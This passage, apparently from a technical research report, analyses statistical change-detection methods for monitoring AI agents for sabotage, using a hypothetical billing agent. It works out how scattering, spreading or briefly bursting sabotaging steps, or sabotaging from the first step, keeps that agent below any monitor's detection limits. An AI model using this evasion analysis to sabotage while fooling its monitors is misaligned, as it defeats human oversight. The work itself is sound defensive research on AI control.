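In the limit of rare false alarms, the delay is |log α| / (KL divergence + |log(1 − ρ)|), where α is the permitted probability of a false alarm. The prior therefore acts like extra evidence at each step, adding 0.01 nats to the running example's 0.045 when ρ = 0.01. Veeravalli and Banerjee checked a more refined version of the formula by simulation. For a shift of 1 and an alarm threshold of p = 0.99, the simulated delay was 13.9 steps, compared with 16.6 from the formula. The simulated false-alarm probability was 0.56%, compared with 0.563% from the formula.

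When misbehaviour is rare, the prior adds almost nothing to the evidence from each step. If one episode in 10,000 contains sabotage, the chance that it starts at a given step is about one in four million. A monitor that raises an alarm only when sabotage is more likely than not would then need about 15 nats of evidence, more than five times what the 60 faint steps contain. A developer may still want to review episodes at a much lower probability, knowing that most of them will be clean.

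If ρ shrinks to zero and the statistic is rescaled accordingly, Shiryaev's rule becomes the Shiryaev-Roberts rule:

Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁) × likelihood ratio of score n, with R₀ = 0

In betting terms, a new gambler arrives with one coin at every step, and all the gamblers stake everything they have on each score. R is their combined wealth, and the CUSUM is the logarithm of the richest gambler's wealth. After the ten scores in the table above, R is about 95 coins. The richest gambler, who arrived at step 6, holds 24.5 of these, so the CUSUM is ln 24.5, or about 3.2 nats.

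This picture also gives the average run length, which is the expected number of steps before an alarm on clean data. The bets are fair on such data, so the gamblers' expected combined wealth after n steps equals the n coins they brought. The average run length therefore equals the average wealth at the alarm, which is at least the threshold. A threshold of 10,000 coins guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000 steps, and this guarantee is less conservative than the CUSUM's. For a shift of 0.5, Moustakides and colleagues find that a threshold of 7,476 coins is enough for that run length.

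*On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2007) proves that the procedure has the smallest average delay when the change lies in the distant future and the monitor restarts after every false alarm. An agent episode does not fit these conditions well, and the choice between Shiryaev-Roberts and the CUSUM makes little difference. For a shift of 0.5 and an average run length of 10,000 steps, Moustakides and colleagues give a worst-case delay of 48.6 steps for the CUSUM and 52.3 for Shiryaev-Roberts. For a distant change, the delays are 45.5 and 44.9 steps, respectively.

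### When the size of the shift is unknown

Both rules require the distribution of scores under sabotage. If a CUSUM is designed for a shift of 0.3, a single step with an extreme score raises its statistic only a little, just as the gambler who bet only on 0.3 gains little from such a step.

The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) doesn't require a shift size chosen in advance, because it maximizes over the size of the shift as well as the starting step. For normal scores with baseline mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best-fitting shift for a stretch of m scores with total T is their mean, T/m, and the log-likelihood ratio of the stretch is T²/(2m). The GLR statistic is the largest such value over all stretches that end at the current step. It therefore captures the full evidence from both brief, large shifts and long, small ones. One score of 6 yields 36/2 = 18 nats, while 60 scores with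 a mean of 0.3 have a total of 18 and yield 324/120 = 2.7 nats.

Choosing the shift after seeing the scores also increases the apparent evidence of a change in clean data. The highest of 400 clean scores is typically close to 3, and treating it as a one-step stretch yields about 4.5 nats, more than the average evidence from the entire faint sabotage. The threshold has to be high enough to allow for this. Ville's inequality does not supply that threshold either when the shift is chosen this way, so the developer has to find it by simulation or from clean episodes. Excluding very short stretches lowers the threshold, but the monitor then misses sabotage confined to a few steps.

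The GLR has no simple recursion, because a new score can change which start fits best. The test must therefore check every possible start at each step. This means 80,200 stretches for a 400-step episode, which is manageable, but 3.2 billion for an episode of 80,000 tokens. Window-limited versions consider only recent starts, and a window of 1,000 tokens reduces the count to about 80 million. Xie and colleagues report that, in certain cases, these versions lose nothing to first order if the window grows suitably with the average run length. They also describe a mixture CUSUM, which averages the likelihood ratio over several shifts instead of maximizing over them.

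### Sabotage that stops

The theory so far assumes that a change lasts until the alarm, but the billing agent's change ends after 60 steps. The CUSUM then falls again by an average of 0.045 nats per step, losing its accumulated evidence over roughly the next 60 steps.

*Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) argues that the usual criteria may be unsuitable when an alarm after the change has ended is as bad as a miss. If the change lasts 60 steps, for example, a delay of 70 steps is no better than one of 700, so minimizing the average delay is the wrong goal. A better goal is to maximize the chance of an alarm within those 60 steps, at a given rate of false alarms.

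A scan statistic suits such a change. It slides a window of fixed length along the episode, adds up the scores inside it and keeps the highest total. With a window of 60 steps, a 400-step episode has 341 positions, and one of them matches the sabotage exactly. Because the onset is unknown, the threshold has to allow for the highest total among all 341 windows. At a 1% false-alarm rate, this raises it from 2.33 to about 3.6 standard deviations, and the scan catches only about one bad episode in five, compared with half if the onset were known. The drop would be larger if the windows overlapped less, because neighbouring windows share most of their scores and rarely produce separate false alarms.

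The developer must also guess the window length, and a wrong guess causes the losses shown earlier for different selections of steps. Running windows of several lengths at once, such as 10, 30, 100 and 300 steps, limits these losses but raises the threshold a little further.

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) has no sharp window. After each score it computes

Zₙ = λ × score + (1 − λ) × Zₙ₋₁

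where λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.02, a score that is 34 steps old counts half as much as the latest one. At the end of the 60 sabotaging steps, this average stands 2.1 of its standard deviations above its clean level, compared with 2.3 for a sum over exactly the right steps. With λ = 0.05 the figure is 1.8, because the average forgets the early sabotage too soon. The EWMA works on raw probe scores and needs no likelihoods, which makes it easy to apply. Choosing λ, however, is again a guess about how long the sabotage lasts.

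### With the whole transcript

To find a single lasting change, the classical offline method tries every split of the finished episode, compares the mean scores before and after each one, and picks the split with the most significant difference. This test is also called CUSUM, but unlike the sequential test of that name, it needs the complete record and has no reset.

If the change may end during the episode, the analyst looks for the stretch of steps with the largest sum of log-likelihood ratios. Page's recursion finds it in one pass. The recursion's highest value is that sum, and the stretch runs from the step after the last reset before this peak to the peak itself. The analyst can therefore read the stretch from an online monitor's CUSUM log.

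When there are several changes of unknown size, the analyst divides the episode into segments, each with its own mean, and chooses the division that fits best after a penalty for each additional segment. Without the penalty, the best division would put every step in its own segment. A common penalty is half the logarithm of the number of observations for each fitted quantity. One interval of sabotage in a 400-step episode has three such quantities (start, end and mean), so the penalty is about 9 nats. The faint sabotage provides 2.7 nats of evidence on average, so the method would usually report no change.

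Even in hindsight, the onset can be located only approximately. For a single lasting shift with long stretches of data on both sides, the error of the best split has a standard deviation of about 5.1 divided by the square of the shift. This is about 5 steps for a shift of 1 and 57 steps for a shift of 0.3. An error of 57 steps is about as long as the sabotage itself, so an investigator would have to check files from well before and after the estimated onset.

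### Training a classifier to supply the increments

A developer rarely has formulas for the two distributions, but may have labelled steps on which to train a classifier. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a step with score x is sabotage are the likelihood ratio multiplied by the ratio of sabotaging to clean steps in the training set. Taking logarithms,

classifier's log-odds = log-likelihood ratio + log(sabotaging training steps / clean training steps)

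A well-trained classifier thus supplies the CUSUM's increment once the developer subtracts the last term. The input x can be a single probe score or an entire activation vector, whose density nobody could write down. *Neural network-based CUSUM for online change-point detection* (Gong, Lee and colleagues, 2022) derives the identity for two classes of equal size, where the last term is zero. It also shows that the logistic loss, the usual training loss for classifiers, reaches its minimum when the network's output equals the log-likelihood ratio.

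Forgetting to subtract the term ruins the test, because the error recurs at every step. With nine clean steps for every sabotaging one, the term is log(1/9), or −2.2 nats. Each faint sabotaging step adds only 0.045 nats on average, so the sum would hardly ever leave zero. An excess of sabotaging steps is just as harmful. If they outnumber clean steps by even 55 to 45, the term is +0.2 nats, and the CUSUM climbs by about 0.155 nats on an average clean step. It would then raise a false alarm at a threshold of 5.8 nats after about 37 clean steps.

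Gong and colleagues also cover the case where no examples of the change are available. Their network trains while the monitor runs, learning to distinguish the most recent observations from a stock of clean reference data. The monitor then applies the network to recent and reference observations held back from training. The increment to the monitor's sum is the difference between the network's average outputs on these two sets, minus a small constant. If nothing has changed, the sets have the same distribution, so the difference averages zero and the constant pulls the sum down. After a change, the network can learn to separate the sets, and the sum rises as long as the average difference exceeds the constant. An agent monitor would have little data for this training, at most 60 sabotaging steps, so the network would probably have to work on tokens instead of steps.

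A real classifier never matches the log-likelihood ratio exactly. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, a single-author preprint, Itkin (2026) derives how this mismatch affects detection delay for independent observations. If an increment Y averages below zero on clean steps and above zero on sabotaging ones, there is a positive number ω for which e^(ωY) averages 1 on clean steps. To first order, the delay is the logarithm of the average run length, divided by the product of ω and the average of Y on sabotaging steps.

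That product is the useful evidence per step, and it can't exceed the KL divergence. Every fair bet of this kind is the likelihood ratio between the clean distribution and some other distribution g. Its evidence per step under sabotage is the KL divergence minus the divergence between the true sabotage distribution and g. It reaches the limit only if g is the true sabotage distribution, in which case Y is a multiple of the log-likelihood ratio.

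Multiplying every increment by the same factor therefore does no harm. An overconfident classifier whose log-odds are all double what they should be raises the same alarms if the threshold is also doubled. A developer who has only raw probe scores can subtract from each one the midpoint between the clean and sabotaging averages, which is the reference value Itkin uses. In the running example the midpoint is 0.15, and x − 0.15 is exactly the log-likelihood ratio divided by 0.3.

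Discarding information about the scores slows detection. If the billing agent's monitor recorded only whether each score was above zero, it would record a positive score on 50% of clean steps and 62% of sabotaging ones. The evidence per step would fall from 0.045 to 0.028 nats, and the first-order delay would rise from 205 steps to about 330.

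## Theoretical limits: short, scattered and correlated evidence

The detection rates and delays so far apply when the sabotaging steps are consecutive, neighbouring scores are independent and every clean episode has the same mean score. Real episodes can violate all three conditions. Each violation makes sabotage harder for any test to detect, and collecting more steps often helps little.

### One large shift in a long episode

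Suppose that k of an episode's n steps have a mean score of δ instead of 0. The total of all n scores then moves by

kδ/√n standard deviations

A single step whose score has a mean of 5 shifts the total score of a 400-step episode by only 0.25 standard deviations. At a 1% per-episode false-alarm rate, a test on the total score detects 1.9% of such episodes, while a test on the highest single score detects about 83%.

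Dilution gets worse as the episode gets longer. To catch half of bad episodes, a test on the total needs shifts that add up to 2.33√n, which is 47 for 400 steps and 658 for 80,000 independent tokens. The threshold for the highest score grows only about as fast as √(2 log n), from 4.05 to 5.16 over the same range.

The maximum also has a weakness, because it depends entirely on the far tail of the clean scores. If the scores are normal, about one clean score in 40,000 exceeds a threshold of 4.05. If they instead follow a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same variance, that threshold produces a false alarm in about half of clean episodes.

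### Bad steps at random positions

In the running example, a scan catches about 20% of episodes with faint sabotage, because the 60 bad steps are consecutive. If the agent scatters them at random over the 400 steps, no window contains many of them. Even a likelihood-ratio test that is given the number of bad steps and the size of the shift, but not which steps are bad, then catches only about 8%. The plain total catches about as many.

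With fewer and larger shifts, the choice of test matters more. Statisticians call this problem sparse-mixture detection. Each score comes from the clean distribution with probability 1 − ε and from a distribution with a higher mean, μ, with probability ε, and the test has to decide whether ε is zero. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, express both quantities in terms of the number of scores:

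ε = n^−β and μ = √(2r log n)

A larger β makes bad steps rarer, and at β = 1/2 there are about √n of them. The highest of n clean scores is roughly √(2 log n), so a typical bad step scores below that if r is less than 1.

When β exceeds 1/2, the total fails because its shift, √n × ε × μ, shrinks to zero as n grows. The maximum can still work if the shifts in the bad scores are large enough. About n^(1−β) scores are bad, and each of these exceeds √(2 log n) with a probability of roughly n^(−(1−√r)²). The expected number of bad scores above that level therefore grows with n only if r is greater than (1 − √(1−β))².

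A likelihood-ratio test that knows β and r can sometimes succeed with smaller shifts. Yuri Ingster worked out the smallest r that suffices, which Donoho and Jin call the detection boundary:

- β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4
- (1 − √(1−β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

Above the boundary, both error rates of the likelihood-ratio test tend to zero as n grows. Below it, the two error rates of every test add up to almost 1, which is no better than guessing. For β above 3/4, the maximum has the same boundary. For β just above 1/2, the maximum requires an r of at least 0.086, while the likelihood-ratio test requires an r barely above 0.

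In that gap, the evidence lies between the bulk of the scores and the very top. Donoho and Jin show that, for r below 1/4, the most informative scores are near 2μ, twice the mean of the bad ones. Clean and bad scores are both rare there, but this is where the bad ones add most to the count relative to its random variation. One of their simulations has a million scores, of which 1,000 have a mean of 2.04. On average, about 23 clean scores exceed 4.07, and the bad ones add about 21 more, which is over four standard deviations of the clean count.

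The table compares three tests on that simulated case and on an episode of 400 steps, 12 of which have a mean score of 2. The last test counts the scores above 4.07 in the first case and above 2.6 in the second. All three tests have a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

| Test | 1,000 bad scores in a million | 12 bad scores in 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Total of all scores | 39% | 13% |
| Highest single score | 17% | 22% |
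| Number of scores above a chosen level | 90% | 37% |

The best level depends on ε and μ, which a monitor does not know. Higher criticism, an idea of the statistician John Tukey's that Donoho and Jin developed, tries many levels. It first converts each score to a p-value, the probability that a clean score would be at least as high. For each level a, it then compares the share of p-values below a with the share expected on clean data, which is a itself, and keeps the largest standardized excess:

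HC = largest value of √n × (share of p-values below a − a) / √(a(1 − a))

Donoho and Jin prove that this statistic succeeds everywhere above the detection boundary, even when ε and μ are unknown. Maximizing the likelihood ratio over both unknowns is less dependable, because the maximized ratio tends to infinity even on clean data.

The boundary is a poor guide to what a monitor can detect in 400 steps, because the proof concerns very long streams. The episode with 12 bad steps has r = 0.33, far above its boundary of 0.09, yet counting detects only 37% of such episodes. Donoho and Jin give a more extreme case, with β = 1/2 and r = 0.05, which is also above the boundary. Even with ten billion observations, the expected excess is only 2.29 standard deviations, below the approximate critical value of 2.50.

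Higher criticism also requires accurate knowledge of the tail of the clean distribution. If the clean scores in the simulated case had a standard deviation of 1.05 instead of 1, about 53 of them would exceed 4.07, a false excess of 30 compared with the real excess of 21. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) describes tests that assume only that the clean distribution is symmetric, but probe scores may well be skewed. If the monitor uses whole activation vectors instead of single scores, it is unclear whether higher criticism can be adapted to give optimal tests, according to *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021).

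### The square-root limit

Another limit applies however cleverly a test combines the scores. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. An alarm is such an event, so its detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most this distance. The distance is awkward to compute for a long record, but Pinsker's inequality bounds it by √(D/2), where D is the KL divergence. For n independent steps, each with a shift of δ, the divergence is nδ²/2, and so

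detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ √(nδ²/4) = δ√n/2

The evidence grows with nδ², where n is the number of steps and δ is the shift per step, while the total deviation is S = nδ. The detection rate can therefore exceed the false-alarm rate by at most S/(2√n). If the total deviation is 0.2√n, the gap is at most 10 percentage points at any episode length. That is a total deviation of 4 over 400 steps, or 57 over 80,000 independent tokens. In both cases, the best test with a 1% false-alarm rate has a detection rate of 1.7%.

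In the running example, the 60 bad steps have a total deviation of 18 and provide 2.7 nats of evidence. If the agent spread that deviation evenly over all 400 steps, each step would shift by 0.045 and the whole episode would provide only 0.4 nats. The best test would then catch about 8% of such episodes, even if the analyst knew that every step was affected. Pinsker's inequality bounds the gap between the detection and false-alarm rates at 45 percentage points in this case, although the largest possible gap is about 35. For the original 60 steps, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 100 points.

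The limit is well known in research on covert radio. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) considers a sender who wants to reach a receiver without a listening warden noticing the transmission. It uses the argument above to prove that the sender can transmit on the order of √n bits in n uses of the channel. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, then as n grows, either the warden is almost certain to notice or the receiver can't decode the message reliably. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) finds the same scaling for a broad class of discrete channels.

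Bash and colleagues' warden does not know the code, so the signal looks like a slight increase in noise variance. A monitor is in a similar position if sabotage raises the probe's score on some steps and lowers it on others. If each step of a 400-step episode has its own shift, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, the episode provides about 0.7 nats of evidence, compared with 18 nats if every step had a shift of +0.3.

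The number of bad steps that can stay hidden at random positions also grows with the square root of the episode's length. If k of n steps have a shift of 1, the record provides at most about 1.7k²/n nats of evidence. This limit is 0.11 nats for both five bad steps in 400 and 50 in 40,000, and Pinsker's inequality then limits the gap between the detection and false-alarm rates to 23 percentage points. An episode 100 times as long can therefore hide ten times as many bad steps, although their share of all steps is a tenth as large. If that share stays the same, the evidence grows in proportion to the length, and the sabotage becomes detectable in a long enough episode.

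These bounds concern deviations in the score. A very damaging act can still produce a small deviation, and a better probe gives the same act a larger one. The calculations also take both score distributions as given, so they do not apply to a model whose activations are shaped to look benign.

### Neighbouring scores that repeat each other

A probe's score on one token or step usually resembles its score on the one before, since the model is still working on the same thing. The average of n such scores is noisier than the average of n independent ones. *Quasi-Reliable Estimates of Effective Sample Size* (2017) gives the factor by which its variance increases for large n. Dividing n by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent scores whose average would be equally noisy:

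effective sample size = n / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …))

where ρⱼ is the correlation between scores j steps apart. If neighbours have a correlation of ρ and the correlation falls by the same factor with each further step, the denominator becomes (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9 it is 19, so 400 steps are worth about 21 independent ones. An exact formula for finite series, which *T-statistic for Autoregressive process* (2018) derives, gives 21.6.

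Because their scores are correlated, the 60 bad steps provide less evidence than four independent steps would. A test on their average catches only about 4% of sabotaged episodes at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 50% if the scores were independent. A developer who overlooks the correlation would set the threshold too low, and so would not notice this loss at first. A test on the 400-step total with a nominal false-alarm rate of 1% would then raise an alarm in 29% of clean episodes.

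For the same reason, scoring each token instead of each step adds less evidence than the larger number of scores would imply. Itkin measured a correlation of 0.94 between the learned scores of neighbouring tokens. If that correlation decayed geometrically, the scores in a 200-token step would provide about as much evidence as seven independent scores.

A monitor can recover some of the loss by predicting each score from its neighbours and testing the difference. Hall and Jin (2010), in *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise*, show that rare shifts are hardest to detect when the noise is independent, provided the test uses any correlation present. If the noise is perfectly correlated, it is the same in every score, and a monitor can subtract it. Standard higher criticism does poorly on correlated scores because it ignores their order.

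This helps more when each shift is brief. With ρ = 0.9, one isolated bad step provides (1 + ρ²)/(1 − ρ²), or 9.5, times as much evidence as it would among independent scores, so a shift of 2 is as easy to detect as a shift of 6.2 among independent scores. The faint sabotage gains much less because neighbouring steps are shifted too, so the prediction already includes most of the shift. Only the first sabotaged step and the first clean step afterwards stand out. The best test, given the exact position of the 60 steps and the exact correlation, detects the sabotage about 10% of the time.

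The gain for isolated steps also assumes that the shift affects only one score. Whatever makes neighbouring clean scores similar may also spread the effect of a bad step over several scores.

### When clean episodes differ from one another

Clean episodes need not have the same mean score. A probe for deception might score slightly higher throughout an episode about marketing copy than throughout one about database indexes. Suppose that these episode-level offsets have a standard deviation of τ. If every step of a bad episode has a shift of δ, the episode's mean differs from that of a typical clean episode by

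δ/√(τ² + 1/n) standard deviations

More steps reduce 1/n but leave τ² unchanged, so the separation never exceeds δ/τ. With δ and τ both equal to 0.3, the separation is 0.92 after 60 steps and 0.99 after 400. Even at the limit of 1, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate catches only about 9% of bad episodes. Without the offsets, a 400-step episode that was bad throughout would have a separation of 6, and the test would almost always catch it.

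An offset acts like a correlation that never decays. Here any two steps of the same episode have a correlation of 0.08, however far apart they are, so even an infinitely long episode provides only as much information as 12 independent scores. Checking only neighbouring steps could easily miss a correlation this small.

Offsets also cause false alarms in running tests. About one clean episode in six has an offset of at least 0.3. A CUSUM designed to detect a shift of 0.3 cannot distinguish such an episode from one with sabotage from the first step, and it will usually raise an alarm well before step 400.

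Researchers already correct activation-based scores for context. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), which tracks personality-like traits in a model's activations, uses simulated 12-turn conversations to set the range of each trait's score and so control for the effect of context. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) subtracts each deception probe's median score on a control dataset from its other scores. This gives the probes a common zero but does not remove differences between episodes. Neither procedure measures how much the means of clean agent episodes vary, so the 0.3 used here is an assumption.

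A developer can reduce the offsets by comparing each episode with clean ones on similar tasks. If task type explains half of the variance between episodes, τ falls from 0.3 to 0.21, the limit rises to 1.4 standard deviations, and the best test catches 18%.

Alternatively, the monitor can compare an episode's steps with earlier steps in the same episode. The offset cancels because both share it, but the baseline has its own error, which depends on how many steps it averages. For different baselines, the table shows how many bad episodes a test on the 60 known sabotaging steps catches at a 1% false-alarm rate.

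| Baseline | Bad episodes caught |
|---|---|
| The episode's true clean mean | 50% |
| The average over all clean episodes | 8% |
| The episode's first 10 steps | 7% |
| The episode's first 100 steps | 31% |
| The episode's first 199 steps | 39% |

A baseline estimated from m independent steps has a variance of 1/m. It is better than the average over all episodes only if 1/m is less than τ², which here requires more than 11 steps. If neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.9, it requires about 200 steps, or half the episode.

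A monitor can avoid fixing the warm-up length in advance by using a self-starting CUSUM, which begins after a few observations and updates its estimates of the mean and standard deviation with each new one. *CUSUM Average Run Length* (Lombard, 2019) reports that the self-starting version has exactly the same average run length as a CUSUM with known parameters, as long as each restart uses fresh warm-up observations, which every new agent episode supplies. This guarantee is an average over many warm-ups, so an unlucky set of early scores can still make false alarms much more frequent in a given episode.

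All methods that estimate a baseline from an episode's early steps depend on those steps being clean. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) points out that an error in the baseline is most likely when the change comes early, because few observations precede it. If sabotage shifts the signal by 0.30 and begins halfway through a 100-step warm-up, it raises the estimated baseline by 0.15, so later bad steps appear to have only half their real shift.

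If the agent sabotages every step from the first, its difference from its own baseline averages zero, and the test flags bad episodes no more often than clean ones. If it stops sabotaging partway through, a test for changes in either direction may detect the drop, but the drop alone does not show which part was bad. That requires comparison with other episodes, which the offsets limit to one standard deviation. Self-baselining also assumes that a clean agent's mean score stays constant, so a switch from reading files to editing them could look like the onset of sabotage.

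### Changes that end before the alarm

A CUSUM with an average run length of 10,000 steps catches the 60-step sabotage before it ends only about 15% of the time. Another rule may do better, but not by an unlimited amount. To keep that average run length, a rule must have some possible onset after which a clean stretch of 60 steps triggers an alarm at most 60/10,000, or 0.6%, of the time. For sabotage that starts there, an alarm before it ends amounts to a test on 60 scores with a 0.6% false-alarm rate. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the chance of catching it is at most

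Φ(0.3 × √60 − 2.51) ≈ 43%

where 2.51 is the value that a clean, normally distributed score exceeds 0.6% of the time. The same calculation shows that sabotage with a shift of 0.3 would have to last at least 135 steps before any rule with this average run length could promise to catch 90% of cases. If it lasts only 60 steps, the shift has to be at least 0.49.

In some monitoring systems, a late alarm counts as a miss. *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection* (2017) gives the example of satellite navigation, where standards specify how quickly the system must warn of a fault. At that time, statisticians knew the best rule only for the case where the alarm must come on the first changed observation, and that rule is Shewhart's chart. With an average of 10,000 steps between false alarms, the chart's threshold is 3.72, and it detects a single changed step with a mean of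 5 about 90% of the time.

*Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (Tajer and Heydari, 2026) extends the theory to alarms that may come within a window of several steps. Its statistic is a shortened version of Shiryaev-Roberts. In the betting picture, a new gambler still arrives at every step, but only those who arrived within the last window count. An alarm sounds when their combined wealth reaches a threshold that depends on the most recent likelihood ratios, because recent evidence may still be useful if the monitor waits for another score. The rule has the highest possible average chance of success when both distributions are known and the scores are independent. For windows of two or more steps, the theory gives only an upper limit on the chance of success at the least favourable onset.

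A version with a fixed threshold is simpler and comes close to the best worst-case performance if the window is long enough. The window must grow beyond Lorden's first-order delay, which is log(average run length) divided by the KL divergence. In the running example, that delay is 205 steps, more than three times the length of the sabotage.

Windowed tests also have difficulty at the start of an episode, because a monitor that waits for a full window of 60 scores can't raise an alarm in the first 59 steps. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* advises against waiting and adjusts the early thresholds to allow for the part of the change that the monitor has not yet seen. The monitor can then raise an early alarm if the first few scores are very high, but faint sabotage will rarely trigger one, because ten steps with a shift of 0.3 provide only 0.45 nats of evidence.

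## Experiments on token streams with a labelled onset

To measure a detection delay, researchers need to know at which token the change began. Either people marked that token by hand or the researchers made the change themselves, for example by appending an attack to a prompt. Most of the experiments below use text features, entropies or log-probabilities, which a monitor can compute from the tokens and the model's predicted probabilities. Only the work on repetition loops uses activations.

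| What changes | Signal | How researchers know the onset |
|---|---|---|
| A model starts to hallucinate | 33 text and probability features | Annotators marked it |
| An attack begins within a user's prompt | Next-token entropy | They appended the attack |
| A model's reasoning degenerates | Entropy and repeated text | They know it only in synthetic streams |
| The author switches between a person and a model | Log-probabilities | They had a model rewrite a passage |
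| A model gets stuck in a loop | Activations | A language model marked it and people checked |

### The onset of a hallucination

Itkin tested change detection on RAGTruth, a public collection of model responses in which annotators marked every made-up passage. The test set has 2,700 responses averaging about 126 tokens, and 943 contain hallucinations. The onset is the first token of the first hallucinated passage.

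Each token has 33 features, including text statistics, estimates of whether one passage supports another, and log-probabilities from the model that wrote the response. The estimated KL divergence between the features of clean and hallucinated tokens is 3.5 nats. If the average run length before a false alarm is 100 clean tokens, Lorden's lower bound on the mean detection delay is (ln 100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

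Itkin compared five detectors. The worst, a CUSUM that treats the features as independent normal variables, had a delay of about 41 tokens because its increments estimate the log-likelihood ratio poorly. The table shows the other four. Delays are averages over the onsets each detector caught, and percentages are the shares of onsets caught.

| Detector | Average run length 100 | Average run length 200 |
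|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on each token | 30.8 tokens (31%) | 35.9 tokens (20%) |
| Decision trees on each token | 17.9 tokens (40%) | 21.4 tokens (33%) |
| Recurrent network | 13.4 tokens (30%) | 14.0 tokens (27%) |
| Recurrent network with a CUSUM | 11.5 tokens (24%) | 13.3 tokens (32%) |

The recurrent network processes the tokens in order and carries information forward, so it accumulates evidence without a CUSUM. The decision trees score each token separately, but unlike logistic regression they can use nonlinear patterns in the features.

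Most of the improvement from 30.8 to 11.5 tokens comes from a better score for each token. Replacing logistic regression with decision trees accounts for 12.9 tokens. Adding a CUSUM to the trees' scores cuts another 4.5 (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 7.1). Replacing the trees with the recurrent network, which also uses context, cuts a further 1.9, but the interval is −1.0 to 4.7, which includes zero. When Itkin retrained the detectors with five random seeds, adding the CUSUM cut 3.4 tokens on average and adding context cut 0.9.

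### Are the faster detectors better?

The recurrent CUSUM is the fastest detector in the table, but it also catches the fewest onsets at a run length of 100. Missing the difficult hallucinations can shorten a detector's average delay, because the average includes only the onsets it catches. At a run length of 200, the recurrent CUSUM catches almost the same share as the decision trees and is still about eight tokens faster. Its speed therefore doesn't come only from catching fewer onsets, but the figures at 100 exaggerate its advantage.

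Itkin also reports censored delays of 56 to 66 tokens. These are averages over all 943 hallucinated responses, with each miss counted as the number of tokens left after the onset. According to the abstract, every detector catches under a third of onsets, but the decision trees catch 40%.

An alarm before the onset also counts as a miss, and such alarms are common at these run lengths. If false alarms came at random, once per 100 tokens on average, about 70% of clean 120-token responses would contain at least one. Premature alarms explain why the recurrent CUSUM catches 19% of onsets at a run length of 50 but 32% at 200. The longer run length requires a higher threshold, which can't produce new alarms, so the gain must come from responses in which the detector no longer raises an alarm too early.

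Suppose the onset comes at token 50 and 80 tokens follow it. An alarm that sounds at random, on average once per 100 tokens, has a 61% chance of staying silent until the onset and then a 55% chance of sounding before the response ends. It therefore "catches" 33% of onsets, with a mean delay of 35 tokens, or a censored delay of about 65 if each miss counts as 80 tokens. The logistic regression, at 31% and 30.8 tokens, is hardly better. Calculated the same way, the censored delay is about 55 tokens for the decision trees and about 64 for the recurrent CUSUM, which reverses their order. These figures depend on where the onsets fall, but they show that catching 30% of onsets means little at this run length.

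The hallucinations are also short. In the training data, a hallucinated token is followed by another 90.7% of the time, so hallucinated passages average about 11 tokens, and only about a third are longer. An alarm 11.5 tokens after the onset will therefore often come after the first hallucinated passage has ended, but it still counts as a detection.

Short passages leave little evidence to add up, and later tokens may add less than the first. Itkin cites *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and colleagues, 2025), which found that the first token of a hallucinated passage is detectable with an AUROC of about 0.8, and later tokens with about 0.5. Itkin's CUSUM still saves 4.5 tokens, which suggests that later tokens carry some evidence with these 33 features. If Snel and colleagues' result held for every detector, scores after the first token would add only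 noise.

### Why the delay is nine times the minimum

A score's useful evidence per token is its average increment after the onset multiplied by ω, the factor that turns the increments into fair bets on clean tokens. For Itkin's recurrent network, ω is 0.95 and the average increment is 0.82 nats, which gives 0.78 nats per token, less than a quarter of the estimated 3.5 nats in the features. At that rate, the first-order delay for a run length of 100 is ln 100/0.78, or 5.9 tokens.

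When the increments are roughly normal, the same quantity is half the squared gap between the clean and hallucinated averages, with the gap measured in standard deviations. The gap is about 1.3 for the recurrent network and 0.8 for logistic regression. Rescaling the log-odds does not change the gap, and a more flexible recalibration, which can stretch some parts of the scale and compress others, raised the network's evidence only from 0.78 to 0.87 nats.

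The CUSUM uses about 90% of the information in the network's score, so most of the evidence is lost when the network compresses 33 features into one number. Hallucination changes the spread of the features more than their averages, and the shift in averages accounts for only 0.40 of the 3.5 nats. A sum of linear scores can't use a change in spread. Itkin also tried a CUSUM that tracks changes in the features' variances and covariances, and it caught 6.5 percentage points more onsets than the decision trees, though only for models with public weights.

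Adding features does not always improve detection. Itkin had one of the models generate each response five more times and measured how far the new versions contradicted the original. These measurements added an estimated 0.83 nats, but a recurrent network trained with the extra features detected hallucinations no faster and no better.

The estimate of 3.5 nats is also uncertain. It assumes independent, normally distributed features, and a method without that assumption gives 2.8 nats and a minimum delay of 1.6 tokens. Some features are also averages over several tokens, so neighbouring tokens share some of their evidence. This overlap would raise the minimum delay and narrow the gap between the detectors and the minimum, whereas Itkin concludes that the true gap is larger than reported.

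In theory, correlation between scores should make the delay much longer. Neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.94, and over a long stretch about 22 of them provide as much evidence as one independent score. With that correction, the formula for long runs predicts a delay of 126 tokens, more than ten times the observed 11.5. The formula assumes that a detector collects evidence over many correlation times, but the recurrent CUSUM usually raises its alarm within one. Its run length of 100 tokens between false alarms contains only about five independent scores. A monitor that had to run for thousands of tokens between false alarms would come closer to meeting the formula's assumption, so the observed delay may not apply to it.

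### Attacks that keep entropy high

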